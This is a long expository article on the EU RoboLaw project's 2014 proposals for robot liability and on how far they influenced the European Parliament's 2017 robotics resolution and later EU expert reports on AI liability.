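# RoboLaw's legacy in EU debates on AI regulation and liability

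## What RoboLaw proposed, 2012–2014

RoboLaw was a European research project on the law and ethics of robotics. The Scuola Superiore Sant'Anna, a university in Pisa, led it, with partners in Tilburg, Berlin and Munich. Work began in 2012 and cost about €1.9 million, of which the European Commission paid €1.4 million, according to an *Economist* article excerpted in *Robot jurisprudence* (Siegel, 2014). The consortium released its main product, the "Guidelines on Regulating Robotics", on 22 September 2014 and presented them at the European Parliament two days later.

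RoboLaw responded to a complaint from people who build robots. According to the project's *Final Report Summary*, they felt unable to work out their legal risks and duties until someone had examined how the law applied to their machines. The consortium surveyed several legal systems, found no regulation specific to robots in those countries, and then studied four technologies in depth: automated cars, surgical robots, robotic prostheses and care robots. The Tilburg group studied the cars, Pisa and Munich shared the surgical robots, and Pisa studied the prostheses and care robots.

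Andrea Bertolini and Erica Palmerini, two private-law scholars from Pisa, wrote a shorter paper, *Regulating Robotics: a Challenge for Europe*, for the Parliament session. It appeared in *Upcoming Issues of EU Law* (Heusel, Ballesteros and colleagues, 2014). Palmerini was the project's scientific coordinator. Bertolini wrote the chapters on liability, and in places he went further than his colleagues. The Guidelines and the Parliament paper overlap a good deal, but some of the boldest ideas that people associate with RoboLaw are easiest to find in the paper.

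### Who pays for an accident

Most of those ideas concern liability, the law that determines whether an accident victim must bear the loss or can pass it to someone else.

Under fault-based liability, a victim can recover damages only from a person who acted wrongfully or carelessly. *Self-driving cars and the chilling effect of liability law* (Schellekens, 2015) describes one test of carelessness, from the American judge Learned Hand. A person is careless if they omit a precaution that costs less than the damage it would avert multiplied by the probability of that damage. If a €100 guard on a machine would remove a one-in-a-thousand chance of a €200,000 injury, the expected damage is €200, so leaving off the guard is careless.

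Strict liability applies regardless of how careful the defendant was. In Germany, the holder of a car is liable for injuries that arise from its operation, however well he maintained it. The driver, by contrast, is not liable if he proves that he was not at fault.

Product liability is the producer's liability for defective goods. In RoboLaw's day, the EU's 1985 Product Liability Directive governed it, and a new directive replaced that one in 2024. Article 1 of the 1985 directive makes the producer liable for damage caused by a defect in the product, even if the producer was not careless. Article 4 requires the victim to prove the damage, the defect and the causal link between them. Under Article 6, a product is defective if it lacks the safety "which a person is entitled to expect". Article 7 includes the development risk defence, which matters a great deal for new technology. Under this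 defence, the producer is not liable if scientific and technical knowledge at the time the product entered circulation did not allow anyone to discover the defect.

Under the directive, victims therefore do not have to prove that the producer was careless, but they must still show what was wrong with the machine to get any compensation from the producer. If the machine is complicated, this may require expensive experts.

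### Why there should be no law of robots

Bertolini and Palmerini began by explaining why the word "robot" is hard to define. It comes from Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.*, and engineers have never agreed on a technical meaning. Dictionaries describe a machine that looks human, which leaves out robotic vacuum cleaners. Defining robots by their autonomy doesn't work either, because a cash dispenser operates unattended and nobody calls it a robot, while a surgical robot may do only what the surgeon at the console commands. Bertolini and Palmerini eventually offered a definition that covers both physical machines and pure software, whether autonomous or remote-controlled, but they meant it only as a description, and no rule could be based on it.

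A lawyer might reply that the label hardly matters, because the strain on the law comes from autonomy, or the capacity to learn. The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that learning machines open a "responsibility gap". A programmer cannot inspect what a neural network has stored, or foresee what it will do with it, so holding the programmer liable for the result seems unjust. Bertolini (2013) gave several replies in *Robots as Products*, an article that RoboLaw helped to fund.

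Bertolini argued that much of the unpredictability belongs to the design phase. A guide dog has to finish its training before it is given to a blind person, and he thought the same should apply to a neural network. A producer who lets the machine keep learning after the sale has chosen to do so and should be responsible for that choice. Matthias had imagined a lift that learns an office building's traffic patterns and strands an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour, so that he misses a meeting. Bertolini answered that anyone can foresee changes in an office building's traffic, and that the lift should have had an override.

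He also denied that liability rests on control. Employers pay for harm that their employees do at work, and in some legal systems parents pay for harm done by their children, who are less predictable than any existing robot. The law makes them liable for other reasons, such as who profits from the activity or who can best insure against it. This is his strongest reply because it does not depend on how the technology develops, whereas the guide-dog reply works only for machines whose behaviour settles before they reach the customer.

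Bertolini allowed that "strong" autonomy, meaning self-awareness and free will, would fundamentally change how the law should treat robots, but no robot had it. Without it, he argued, robots are products, and their sophistication alone does not justify treating them differently from other products.

RoboLaw took a functional approach, which considers how a rule affects people's incentives and fundamental rights. A robot vacuum cleaner and a driverless car both move around without supervision, but only the car raises a serious legal problem. A driverless car and a prosthetic arm have little in common technically, yet both raise the question of who pays when they malfunction. The right answer may differ, because millions of people might buy the car and few will need the arm. RoboLaw therefore favoured a case-by-case approach, in which lawmakers take one class of application at a time. Bertolini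 contrasted this with a 2012 proposal by Christophe Leroux and colleagues, who had looked for rules common to most robots.

In this scheme, machines must not damage fundamental rights, and technologies that advance those rights deserve help. Palmerini's part of the Parliament paper contemplates even a ban or moratorium where careful design cannot prevent the damage. Palmerini also sees a ground for giving developers of assistive robots more favourable rules, because such robots may serve disabled people's rights to independence and inclusion.

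The functional approach is not neutral, because somebody has to decide that a technology is desirable before adjusting the law in its favour. RoboLaw's choice of cases made that decision look easier than it usually is, since three of the four came from healthcare. Bertolini explained in Robohub's *RoboLaw* (2014) that the project left out drones and military robots partly because its engineers had other specialities.

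### The technology-chilling argument

RoboLaw raised the concern that the 1985 directive, even if it could cope with robots as products, might discourage the development of useful machines. Producers who face high or unpredictable liability costs may delay a product or never build it, which RoboLaw called a technology-chilling effect.

Schellekens, who wrote the Guidelines' chapter on cars, gives the clearest account of how the chilling effect would arise. If automated cars became slightly safer, on average, than human drivers, society should want them on the road immediately, since the number of accidents would fall. But only large-scale use can prove that average, and a court judging a single crash may well ask instead whether a good human driver would have avoided it. Automated cars fail in different ways from people, so the answer will sometimes be yes, even for a car that saves lives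 overall. The manufacturer foresees this and the bad publicity, so it waits until the car can match the best human driver. This delay is the chilling effect, and it allows accidents that the earlier car would have prevented.

The mechanism is plausible, but there is little evidence that it operates. Schellekens relied partly on an unpublished report of a meeting that RoboLaw held with industry and others in Munich in October 2013. At that meeting, however, a representative of a major car maker said the company would assume complete liability when necessary. Schellekens also acknowledged that other scholars saw no large risk of a chilling effect in Europe. RoboLaw's final report is suitably careful, calling the effect on cars "a distinct possibility".

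Bertolini and Palmerini's argument also depended on the claim that product liability does little to improve safety, since otherwise relaxing it would lead to more deaths. As evidence, they wrote that the United States had exempted makers of commercial aircraft from liability, and that "recent studies" (which they did not name) showed no increase in accidents, while an industry close to collapse recovered. On Robohub, Bertolini identified the statute as the General Aviation Revitalization Act (GARA).

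That example is weak evidence. The 1994 act covers small aircraft outside scheduled passenger service, and it generally bars suits against the manufacturer only once the aircraft or part is 18 years old. Makers of new planes remained as liable as before, so we can infer very little from the accident figures about what happens when lawmakers lift liability from a new product, which is the case relevant to RoboLaw. Aviation also has unusually strict safety certification, which may have kept accidents down whatever the courts did. Writing about cars, Schellekens argued that market forces could make product liability unnecessary, as some scholars hold, only where safety regulation is strong, and the authorities were still struggling to define what makes an automated car roadworthy. In 2015 the British government chose a code of practice for road tests because certification rules would have taken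 too long to write.

### Splitting safety from compensation

A single product liability lawsuit is meant both to make producers careful and to compensate the victim. The Parliament paper's central proposal is to separate these aims, at least for some machines.

RoboLaw proposed regulating safety through technical standards. European standards bodies would write detailed requirements for a single class of device, such as upper-limb prostheses, and revise them often. The law would forbid producers to sell devices that didn't conform. Existing rules were much too general. The EU's medical devices directive covered both surgical gloves and exoskeletons, and neither the European bodies nor the International Organization for Standardization had written a standard for robotic prostheses. A producer who met all the existing requirements could also still lose a lawsuit after an accident. Under the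 proposal, certification would justify some relief from liability.

Victims could then be compensated in another way, and Bertolini considered the options. A liability exemption gives the producer certainty but leaves the victim with nothing unless someone else pays. A liability cap still requires the victim to win a trial first. The 1985 directive already allowed member states to cap liability for identical items with the same defect at 70 million ECU or more. A cap that is too high changes nothing, and one that is too low leaves the victim with too little. A no-fault scheme is a fund that pays once the victim shows that the accident is of a kind it covers. Payment is quick and fairly certain, though usually lower than a court would award. New Zealand has the broadest such scheme. The standard objection is moral hazard, meaning that people may take less care if they know a fund will pay.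 Bertolini thought that administrative penalties, criminal law and the safety standards could partly address this.

The proposal depends on the standards, but in an earlier chapter of the same paper Palmerini observes that standards bodies are largely private, that their legitimacy is open to question, and that they address physical safety but not other rights. If a standard is weak or late, a victim can at least sue under the old system, but a producer exemption would remove that option.

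### Cars

RoboLaw's documents were not entirely consistent about cars. The Guidelines, as quoted in Live Science's *Robot Laws*, describe the ideal as a system in which accident victims obtain compensation through insurance instead of product liability. The final report adds that insurance could reduce the chilling effect while preserving manufacturers' incentive to build safe vehicles, and it recommends seriously considering the Swedish model. CMS's *Autonomous vehicles law and regulation in Sweden* explains that in Sweden the injured person claims directly from the vehicle's insurer, without anyone first having to establish who was primarily responsible.

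Bertolini and Palmerini set out two versions. In one, the owner of a driverless car must buy insurance that covers harm to third parties. In the other, victims claim from their own insurer or a special fund, and need only prove that a driverless car was involved. But an insurer that has paid a victim may then sue the manufacturer (an action in recourse), which would again discourage innovation. The Parliament paper therefore suggests exempting producers whose cars met the standards and held a certificate. Schellekens would instead leave manufacturers with some liability, so that the law can correct one that sells an unsafe car.

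### Prostheses

A robotic prosthesis reads biological signals from its wearer and turns them into movement. Because it goes wherever the wearer goes, the same fault can do almost no damage or a great deal. A robotic hand that loses its grip may only break a cup, but if the wearer is driving, the car may leave the road and injure both the wearer and a pedestrian.

Under the 1985 directive, the producer of the hand is liable for all of this if the victims can prove that the hand was defective and that the defect caused the crash. The pedestrian will often have an easier claim against the car's holder or insurer. The wearer has no such alternative, and may lose the case and bear the loss alone if the crash destroyed the hand or if its records don't show whether the motor failed or the wearer gave a clumsy command. The producer cannot tell in advance whether a given fault will break a cup or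 kill someone, and will find that risk hard to insure.

Bertolini and Palmerini proposed a fund from which the wearer of a prosthetic hand and a pedestrian injured in a crash could both claim. They would have to show that the accident involved the use of the prosthesis, but not that the hand was defective. The fund would refuse a claim only if someone caused the accident intentionally or if its cause had nothing to do with the hand. The wearer could not sue the producer of a certified hand. The producer would instead pay into the fund beforehand, through a tax or a percentage of the price, and the state might add a subsidy. People could still argue about whether the hand played any part in the crash, but that is much easier to argue about than the design of a neural interface.

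Bertolini argued for a fund for prostheses, rather than ordinary insurance as for cars, because prostheses have few users and he expected that private insurers would not cover them. His legal argument for treating prostheses differently rested on the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, which the EU had ratified in 2010 and whose Article 4 commits its parties to promote the development of assistive technology. An Italian commentary, *Le Guidelines on Regulating Robotics* (2015), attributes the same fund to the Guidelines, but it also draws on the Parliament paper. The Guidelines certainly addressed the status of the device. Live Science reports that they treat it as an object before implantation and as part of the human body afterwards.

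### Surgical robots

With surgical robots, the fear was that patients would sue the wrong party. Patients must prove negligence when they sue a surgeon but not when they sue the manufacturer, so lawyers have a reason to present a surgeon's mistake as a defect in the machine. Only a few companies made such robots, and many of these claims might keep new companies out of the market. The remedy in the Parliament paper, which cites the Guidelines' chapter on surgery, was to limit the patient's right to sue the manufacturer. The patient would sue the surgeon for malpractice and the hospital for a failure of the machine, and the hospital could then recover damages from the manufacturer if the robot was at fault.

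This is slightly at odds with the treatment of cars, where Bertolini thought that recourse by an insurer would leave most of the chilling effect in place. Perhaps a hospital is better than a patient at distinguishing a defective robot from a surgeon's error, and would bring fewer weak claims. He raised that possibility for car insurers only in a footnote.

Two other proposals for surgery did not depend on a theory of liability. The leading system, the da Vinci, could record every command it received during an operation, but patients and hospitals normally had no direct access to the recording. Bertolini and Palmerini wanted patients to have it on request. The EU's AI Act later required broader record-keeping for high-risk systems. The second proposal concerned training. Any doctor with access to a surgical robot could operate with it, trained or not, so both the Guidelines and the paper called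 for professional requirements. The paper describes a European certificate. Surgeons would earn it through lessons, simulator work, supervised operations and a final exam, and would have to renew it.

### Care robots and legal personhood

Care robots were the least settled case. They might fetch objects, remind people to take medicine or help them wash, and they would do so in so many different homes that Bertolini expected some of the consequences to be unforeseeable. The development risk defence might then protect the producer and leave the victim without compensation. A year earlier, in *Robots as Products*, he had argued that the law's notion of foreseeability was flexible enough to cover machines that act unpredictably, but he now thought it might not be flexible enough for care robots.

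He suggested black boxes that would record what the robot sensed and which choices it made. He also suggested, for some cases, making the robot a legal person, much like a company. The robot would hold its own capital, take on obligations, and pay for the damage it caused. It might earn fees, part of which would go to the owner as a dividend while the rest covered claims. The purpose was financial, and Bertolini and Palmerini were explicit that legal personhood did not imply that the robot was an autonomous creature with interests.

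It is hard to see what this kind of personhood would add. Bertolini had already explained in 2013 that it mainly caps liability. Some human or company must put up the capital, and if the robot charges for its services, its users in effect pay a tax towards future accidents. A no-fault fund or compulsory insurance can spread the cost just as well, and the Parliament paper concedes that insurance could achieve some of the same results. The idea nonetheless stayed in public debate longer than the black boxes or the surgeon's certificate, since the European Parliament's *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017) included a legal status for robots among its requests.

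## The Parliament's 2017 robotics resolution and judgements of RoboLaw's influence

A legal status for robots appears in both the 2014 workshop paper and the 2017 resolution, but this does not prove that the Parliament got the idea from RoboLaw. People working on the same problem often reach the same answer, and lawyers had debated legal personhood for artificial intelligence since at least the early 1990s.

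Claims about RoboLaw's legacy can rest on three kinds of evidence. The strongest is documented influence, where a later text cites RoboLaw or someone who helped write that text has said they drew on RoboLaw. Shared authors are weaker evidence. If a member of RoboLaw later advised the Parliament, they probably presented their ideas, but the Parliament may have ignored them. Resemblance between two texts is the weakest evidence, although it counts for more when the wording matches or the shared detail is unusual.

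### From the workshop to the vote

The Parliament's Legal Affairs Committee had asked for the paper by Bertolini and Palmerini. According to Heusel and colleagues, robotics was one of five topics chosen for the workshop of 24 September 2014, which was partly about legal questions likely to arise before 2019. On 20 January 2015 the committee set up a working group on robotics and artificial intelligence, chaired by Mady Delvaux, a former minister from Luxembourg who was new to the Parliament. According to the European Parliament's *Working Group on Robotics and Artificial Intelligence*, the group's task was to hear experts and prepare for civil law rules.

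Delvaux's first version appeared on 31 May 2016 as the European Parliament's *Draft Report with recommendations to the Commission on Civil Law Rules* (2016). The European Parliament's *Report with recommendations to the Commission on Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017) contains the final committee text and opinions from six other committees. The Legal Affairs Committee approved the text by 17 votes to 2, with 2 abstentions. On 16 February 2017 the Parliament adopted the resolution by 451 votes to 138, with 20 abstentions. The resolution was a non-binding request under Article 225 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which allows the Parliament to ask the Commission to propose legislation. The Commission may decline if it gives reasons.

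The best evidence of RoboLaw's influence is an interview Delvaux gave while her draft was before the other committees. In *A European perspective on robot law*, Weng (2016) asked her how it differed from RoboLaw's Guidelines. She replied that the project "laid the cornerstone of our work in the European Parliament". She had learned of it at a workshop in autumn 2014, almost certainly this one, and thought it would have been a shame not to respond. Politicians tend to praise research when an interviewer brings it up, and Weng had co-founded an initiative called ROBOLAW.ASIA. But Delvaux named the occasion, and the dates fit. She didn't say which of RoboLaw's proposals she had in mind.

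The texts offer little evidence of RoboLaw's influence, because neither the draft report nor the resolution names the project. In the explanatory statement, the committee acknowledged contributions from experts "from very diverse backgrounds" but did not identify them. The Parliament did cite a study on cyber-physical systems from its own technology-assessment panel, STOA, whose staff also helped to write the ethical charter annexed to the resolution. The annex mentions a European research project "dedicated to robotics and neuroscience", but this is probably a different project, since RoboLaw was about law and ethics.

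Whoever drafted Delvaux's sentence on surgical robots very probably had Bertolini and Palmerini's workshop paper to hand. Bertolini and Palmerini wanted the EU to set "minimal professional requirements that the surgeon must show" before operating with a robot. In her draft, Delvaux called for "minimum professional requirements that a surgeon must meet". Both sentences continue with "in order to be allowed to use", and both texts appeal to "the highest degree of professional competence" and to the protection of patients' health. Paragraph 33 of the resolution contains a slightly longer version of the sentence, without the paper's European certificate and final exam.

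The Committee on the Environment, Public Health and Food Safety seems to have used the paper too. In an opinion that its members approved by 61 votes to none, it asked for special attention to the use of care and medical robots "by impaired users or in emergency situations", the two situations in which Palmerini had feared that people could not control a care robot. It also wanted to encourage the free movement of surgeons who use robots, as the paper had argued. Citing Article 4 of the UN disability convention, it called on the Commission and member states to promote assistive technology "through liability schemes that are different from those currently applicable". This request summarises RoboLaw's legal case for treating prostheses differently. Paragraph 40 of the resolution keeps the reference to Article 4 but omits the words about liability.

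However, the environment committee did not always follow RoboLaw. It wanted hospitals or manufacturers to carry more liability so that robots would not increase doctors' liability, whereas RoboLaw had wanted to shield manufacturers of surgical robots from patients' lawsuits.

### Definitions and sectors

RoboLaw had advised lawmakers not to base rules on a definition of robots, but the European Parliament asked for common EU definitions in the first paragraph of its recommendations and listed the characteristics of a "smart robot". Such a robot acquires autonomy through sensors or by exchanging data, has at least a minor physical support, adapts its behaviour to its environment, and is not alive in the biological sense. Learning from experience is an optional criterion.

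The law firm Covington & Burling, writing in the National Law Review, traced the Parliament's list of smart robot characteristics to RoboLaw, which had proposed to classify robots by five features: their physical or virtual nature, their autonomy, their function, the environment they work in, and how they interact with people. Both lists include autonomy and physical form, but RoboLaw's features describe how robots differ, while the Parliament's characteristics are conditions a machine must meet to count as a smart robot. RoboLaw's scheme therefore covers both a remote-controlled surgical arm and a program with no body. The program does not meet the Parliament's conditions, and the surgical arm probably doesn't either.

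The Legal Affairs Committee heard about this problem from Nathalie Nevejans, a law scholar at the Université d'Artois, whom it had commissioned to study Delvaux's draft. In *European Civil Law Rules in Robotics* (2016), she observed that the draft was about smart autonomous robots but also covered surgical robots, which surgeons mostly operate remotely, and drones, most of which have a pilot.

Nevejans also foresaw a practical difficulty with a separate liability regime for autonomous robots. After an accident, each side would argue for the regime that suited it, and the court would need an expert to assess the robot's abilities before it could decide which law applied. RoboLaw also considered autonomy a poor basis for special rules. But Nevejans suggested applying the new provisions to all robots, the opposite of the case-by-case approach.

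The resolution's layout looks more like RoboLaw's work. It has separate headings for autonomous vehicles, care robots, medical robots, and human repair and enhancement, which correspond closely to the project's four case studies. It also covers drones, which RoboLaw had left out. Under these headings, though, the Parliament often pursued other concerns. RoboLaw's main question about prostheses was who should pay for an accident, while the Parliament, following its consumer protection committee, worried about wearers whose supplier stops maintaining the device or updating its software. It suggested that manufacturers deposit their designs and source code with independent bodies, much as publishers deposit books in a national library, so that someone could keep the device working.

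On care robots, the Parliament's members wrote mainly about the danger that machines would replace human contact. They covered liability for all robots in a single section, although liability was the area where RoboLaw most wanted separate solutions.

A weaker parallel with RoboLaw appears in paragraph 12, where the Parliament recommended a black box for advanced robots to record their operations and the logic behind their decisions. Bertolini had suggested something similar for care robots, mainly to help victims prove a malfunction. But the Parliament's stated reason was transparency, and the idea was not in Delvaux's draft, so it may not have come from RoboLaw.

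### Insurance, funds and risk management

The Parliament proposed requiring producers or owners of some categories of robot to buy insurance, and setting up a fund for accidents that no insurance covered. It asked the Commission to study whether there should be one fund for all smart robots or one for each category, and whether contributors should pay once or at intervals. Another option was to give each robot a registration number, so that anyone who dealt with it could look up its fund and the limits of the fund's liability for property damage. The Commission was also asked to consider limiting the liability of manufacturers, programmers, owners and users who paid into the fund.

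This last option is close to RoboLaw's scheme for prostheses, in which the producer contributed to a fund and the wearer gave up the right to sue. But RoboLaw offered that protection only to producers whose devices met strict technical standards. The Parliament also supported technical standards, but did not make limited liability depend on them.

The resolution also adopted a principle that RoboLaw's scheme might have violated. According to paragraph 52, future legislation must not restrict the damages that victims can recover, or the forms of compensation, solely because a "non-human agent" caused the harm, except in cases of property damage. If a robotic hand failed and injured its wearer, for example, a no-fault fund might promptly pay €200,000 and bar any lawsuit against the producer, even though a court would have awarded €300,000. The scheme's defenders could answer that it treats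 the wearer differently because prostheses have social value, not because a robot caused the injury. Even so, the wearer would receive less than someone injured by an ordinary product, which paragraph 52 seems intended to prevent.

In her draft, Delvaux had proposed strict liability "as a rule". The victim would have to prove the damage and show that the robot's harmful behaviour caused it. In the resolution, the Parliament instead asked the Commission to evaluate whether to apply strict liability or a risk-management approach. The Parliament explained that the risk-management approach focuses on the person who can minimise risks and deal with their negative effects, rather than on whoever "acted negligently".

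Strict liability and risk management can be combined, because strict liability determines what the victim has to prove and risk management determines whom the victim should sue. If a delivery robot knocks over a pedestrian, strict liability spares her from proving that anyone was careless, but lawmakers still have to decide whether the manufacturer, the software supplier or the shop that runs the robot should pay. They might choose the shop, because it decides where the robot goes and can easily insure it, and then make the shop strictly liable. Delvaux's draft had combined the two ideas in a recital about strict liability "based on who is best placed to insure".

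The risk-management option may well have come from Bertolini. The Scuola Superiore Sant'Anna's *Dr. Bertolini will present his research on the Regulation of Robotics* (2016) announced in March that he would speak about "risk management solutions for robotic products" at a public hearing of the Legal Affairs Committee. The option is missing from the May draft but appears in the final text. This evidence links the option to RoboLaw through a shared author, but someone else may have proposed the change.

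Bertolini also told EU Reporter that the EU should set up a European Robotics Agency to develop technological standards. The Parliament asked the Commission to consider an agency for robotics and artificial intelligence, although this agency would mainly have monitored robots and advised public bodies.

### Electronic persons

In the last and most controversial option on its list, the Parliament asked the Commission to consider creating, "in the long run", a legal status for robots, so that the most sophisticated autonomous ones could be "electronic persons" responsible for making good the damage they cause. Delvaux had told Weng that this was a possible second step, after more urgent problems such as self-driving cars and drones.

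Her draft had gone further, giving electronic persons "specific rights and obligations" and stating that the more autonomous a robot was, the less responsible other parties should be. The Parliament removed the reference to rights and reversed the second point, so that greater autonomy and longer training would mean more responsibility for the robot's trainer. It also added that, for the time being, responsibility must lie with a human.

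Bertolini and Palmerini treated personhood as an accounting device, like a company. Investors might hold shares in a robot, and the robot might carry out transactions that someone had expressly authorised, such as a sale. The robot would not need to be especially intelligent. The Parliament reserved the status for sophisticated autonomous robots, and supported this with recitals about machines that increasingly resemble agents and are harder to regard as simple tools. Its proposal was similar, but was based on the robot's autonomy, which RoboLaw had rejected as a reason for special rules.

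Nevejans attacked the draft's version of the idea. She accepted that its purpose was practical and that Delvaux had not claimed robots were conscious. But a company can act in law only because people stand behind it. If people also stand behind the electronic person, she argued, it is an elaborate and pointless construction. If they do not, the law treats a machine without will or feelings as an actor, which she thought impossible now and for a long time to come. She also feared that the status would bring unwanted rights and blur the line between people and machines.

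In the draft, Delvaux suggested that payments to robots for their services could go into the compensation fund, much like Bertolini's suggestion that a robot might charge fees and keep part of them to cover claims. The clause described a way to fund compensation, but it was easy to mistake for a claim about the status of robots. Nevejans took it as an example of a right to remuneration, and asked whether a care robot could demand a salary before it started looking after an elderly person. The clause does not appear in the resolution.

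The dispute continued after "rights" was removed. In April 2018, more than 150 experts in robotics, law, ethics and other fields signed an open letter to the Commission opposing electronic personhood. They argued that the Parliament had overestimated what robots could do. Like Nevejans, they also argued that the company was a poor model for electronic personhood because human beings represent and direct it.

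That objection works against a robot that is supposed to act for itself, but not against RoboLaw's version, in which a human supplies the capital and collects the dividends. Such an arrangement could still be useful, as it is for companies, whose owners benefit greatly from not being liable for the company's debts. The law can grant this protection without deciding what a company or a robot really is.

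A better objection to electronic personhood is that existing legal tools already serve its purposes, as Bertolini and Palmerini had partly conceded. Nevejans argued that insurance, perhaps with a compensation fund, would compensate victims far more effectively. Owners who want to keep a robot's debts separate from their own can usually form an ordinary company to own it. An electronic person with little capital also couldn't fully compensate the victim of a serious accident, so lawmakers would have to require more capital or insurance anyway. The Commission's liability experts rejected personhood in 2019.

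### The Commission's reply

The Commission responded on 16 May 2017 and was more interested in liability than in the Parliament's proposed new institutions. According to Covington's account in the National Law Review, the Commission had begun to evaluate the 1985 Product Liability Directive, including how far it could apply to advanced robots and autonomous systems. It would also consider basing liability on who creates a risk or who can manage it. It was reviewing the safety rules for machinery and planned to look at care robots not covered by the medical device rules, such as a robot that fetches things around the house.

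The Commission did not commit to definitions and would first decide whether regulators needed them. It turned down the agency and proposed a high-level advisory body instead. Covington reported no commitment on electronic personhood. Parltrack, a site that follows the Parliament's work, lists the procedure as completed. The Commission had not proposed the robotics directive that the Parliament requested.

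### How others have judged RoboLaw

Covington, which was not part of the project, gave the most generous assessment. It wrote that the resolution "is based on a series of reports prepared by the Robolaw project" and that RoboLaw had "markedly advanced the conversation on robotics globally", but offered little support beyond the supposed link between the two lists of features. "Based on" is too strong, because the resolution asked for a general definition, treated autonomy as the reason for new liability rules, and dropped RoboLaw's argument for favouring prostheses. Delvaux's "cornerstone" is more accurate, since she was describing where the work began.

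Nevejans, another outsider, gave RoboLaw much less prominence. She cited the Guidelines once, in a short history of robot ethics, as the consortium's first ethical and legal recommendations. She did not cite them in her chapter on liability, though several ideas she discussed there were close to RoboLaw's.

The project's own members claimed more influence. In its March 2016 announcement, the Scuola Superiore Sant'Anna wrote that Bertolini's appearance before the committee in September 2014 "triggered an intense political debate within European institutions", which led the Parliament to create its robotics group. The announcement appeared on the website of a summer school that Bertolini ran, so it was partly an advertisement. Delvaux's account partly supports the claim, and the committee set up the group within four months of his appearance. But the committee might have acted anyway, since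 Delvaux noted in her draft that the United States, Japan, China and South Korea were already considering regulation of robotics or had begun to introduce it.

The Parliament also publicly linked itself to the project. Its video about the 2017 report was titled "RoboLaw: Regulating robotics" and included interviews with Delvaux, Bertolini and Palmerini, according to the Scuola Superiore Sant'Anna's *Watch "RoboLaw: Regulating robotics"* (2017). "Robolaw" is also a natural abbreviation for robot law, but the choice of guests suggests that the producers meant the project. The connection continued in April 2018, when Bertolini lectured on "RoboLaw: Liability, Insurance and Other Regulatory Challenges" at an event that Delvaux hosted, according to the Scuola Superiore Sant'Anna's *Dr. Bertolini Speaks at the EU Parliament Workshop "The Economy of Robots"* (2018).

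There are few other independent assessments of RoboLaw as a whole, and hardly any seem to date from 2020 or later. By then the Commission was preparing its own legislation, which was a more pressing subject for scholars than a project that had ended in 2014. No one seems to have published a study that follows the resolution amendment by amendment, which might show who introduced the risk-management option and who cut the words about liability for assistive technology.

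## Expert groups and the AI Act: regulating by level of risk, 2018–2026

The Parliament's robotics directive would have governed machines, but in April 2018 the Commission took up a wider subject. It published a communication on artificial intelligence and a staff paper on liability for "emerging digital technologies", which included software, connected household devices and blockchains as well as robots. Writing separate rules for each class of technology is hard when there are so many. In its February 2020 white paper on AI, the Commission proposed to sort applications by risk and to impose mandatory requirements mainly on the riskiest.

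Two expert groups advised the Commission in the meantime. The High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence, which had 52 members from universities, companies and civil society, published ethics guidelines in April 2019. The guidelines derived their principles from fundamental rights and turned them into seven requirements, including human oversight and transparency, for developers to build into a system's design. RoboLaw had also started from fundamental rights and recommended that designers protect them. This resemblance is weak evidence that the group drew on RoboLaw, because most EU technology policy starts from fundamental rights and EU data protection law already required privacy by design.

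### The 2019 liability report

The second group, the Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies, dealt with RoboLaw's main subject. Its sixteen members met ten times between June 2018 and May 2019 and published *Liability for Artificial Intelligence and Other Emerging Digital Technologies* (2019) in November. The report does not cite RoboLaw, and Bertolini, Palmerini and Schellekens were not members of the group. It does cite the Parliament's 2017 resolution, as background and in discussing legal personhood and compensation funds, so some of RoboLaw's ideas may have reached the group indirectly.

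The experts concluded that national laws already gave victims basic protection, but that complex and opaque technology could make a justified claim too hard to prove. Their guiding principle was "functional equivalence", which meant that a victim should not receive less because a machine does a job that a person used to do. If a hospital would have to pay for a surgeon's misconduct, it should also have to pay when its AI-driven surgical robot malfunctions in a way that nobody could have foreseen. Despite the similar name, this is quite different from RoboLaw's functional approach, under which lawmakers could treat the victims of different machines differently to encourage a useful technology.

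The experts proposed strict liability for technology that carries an increased risk, mainly things that move in public spaces and are heavy or fast enough to do serious harm, such as cars, drones and delivery robots. In one of their examples, a robot carrying heavy parts leaves its path, rolls out of the factory and hits a passer-by, who should be able to claim from the factory without proving that anyone was careless. Surgical and industrial robots that stay in one place would usually not need strict liability, because they endanger few people, and those people can rely on a contract or a workers' compensation scheme.

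The operator, who controls the risk and benefits from the technology, would be strictly liable. An automated car may have two operators, because the owner decides when and where to drive while a company continuously supplies the maps and software updates. The experts would hold liable whichever operator had more control, and thought that legislators should ideally specify in advance who that is, for instance the company that enters the car in the national register. The proposal resembles the risk-management approach in the Parliament's resolution, but the experts presented it in terms of control, benefit and the cheapest way to avoid or insure a loss, which are standard ideas in the economics of liability.

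Operators of less dangerous technology would have duties to choose a suitable system, monitor it and maintain it, and would be liable if they carelessly neglected them. They could also be liable without fault if the machine did the work of a human assistant, as in the hospital example. Each country would then apply its existing rules on when an employer must pay for an assistant's misconduct.

Producers would remain strictly liable for defects, including those introduced by their own software updates. They could not use the development risk defence if they could have predicted that the product might develop in unforeseen ways. The experts considered whether a producer who had followed the safety rules should be presumed not to be at fault and not to have caused the damage. They rejected this because the technology changes faster than the rules. A producer who broke a safety rule would have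 to disprove liability if the damage was of the kind the rule was meant to prevent. RoboLaw's proposal was close to the opposite, since it would have rewarded certified producers with relief from lawsuits.

The experts also answered the technology-chilling argument. They accepted that liability might discourage research, but argued that unsettled liability discourages it more, whereas a clear statute limits the risk and helps make it insurable. They cited no evidence for this, but their argument shows that one can share RoboLaw's worry about unpredictable costs without concluding that producers should pay less.

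The experts' proposals on evidence are closer to RoboLaw's. Bertolini had suggested black boxes for care robots, and the experts wanted producers to build in logging wherever the records would normally be essential after an accident and the cost and loss of privacy were acceptable. By this test, an automated car should keep a log, but a talking doll should not, because its log would contain a child's conversations. If the log was missing, or the defendant refused to hand it over, the court would apply a rebuttable presumption that it would have proved the victim's point. For example, if two automated cars collided after exchanging signals about which should go first, and one owner withheld her car's records, the court would presume that her car had signalled that it would give way and then driven on.

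Victims would normally still have to prove what caused the harm, but courts could make this easier. The experts imagined a delivery robot that injures a pedestrian. It may have been defective from the start, the retailer may have skipped an update, an employee may have overloaded it, a hacker may have taken control, or teenagers may have jumped on it. If the causes the retailer is responsible for are together much more likely than the others, the retailer should have to prove that none of them caused the accident.

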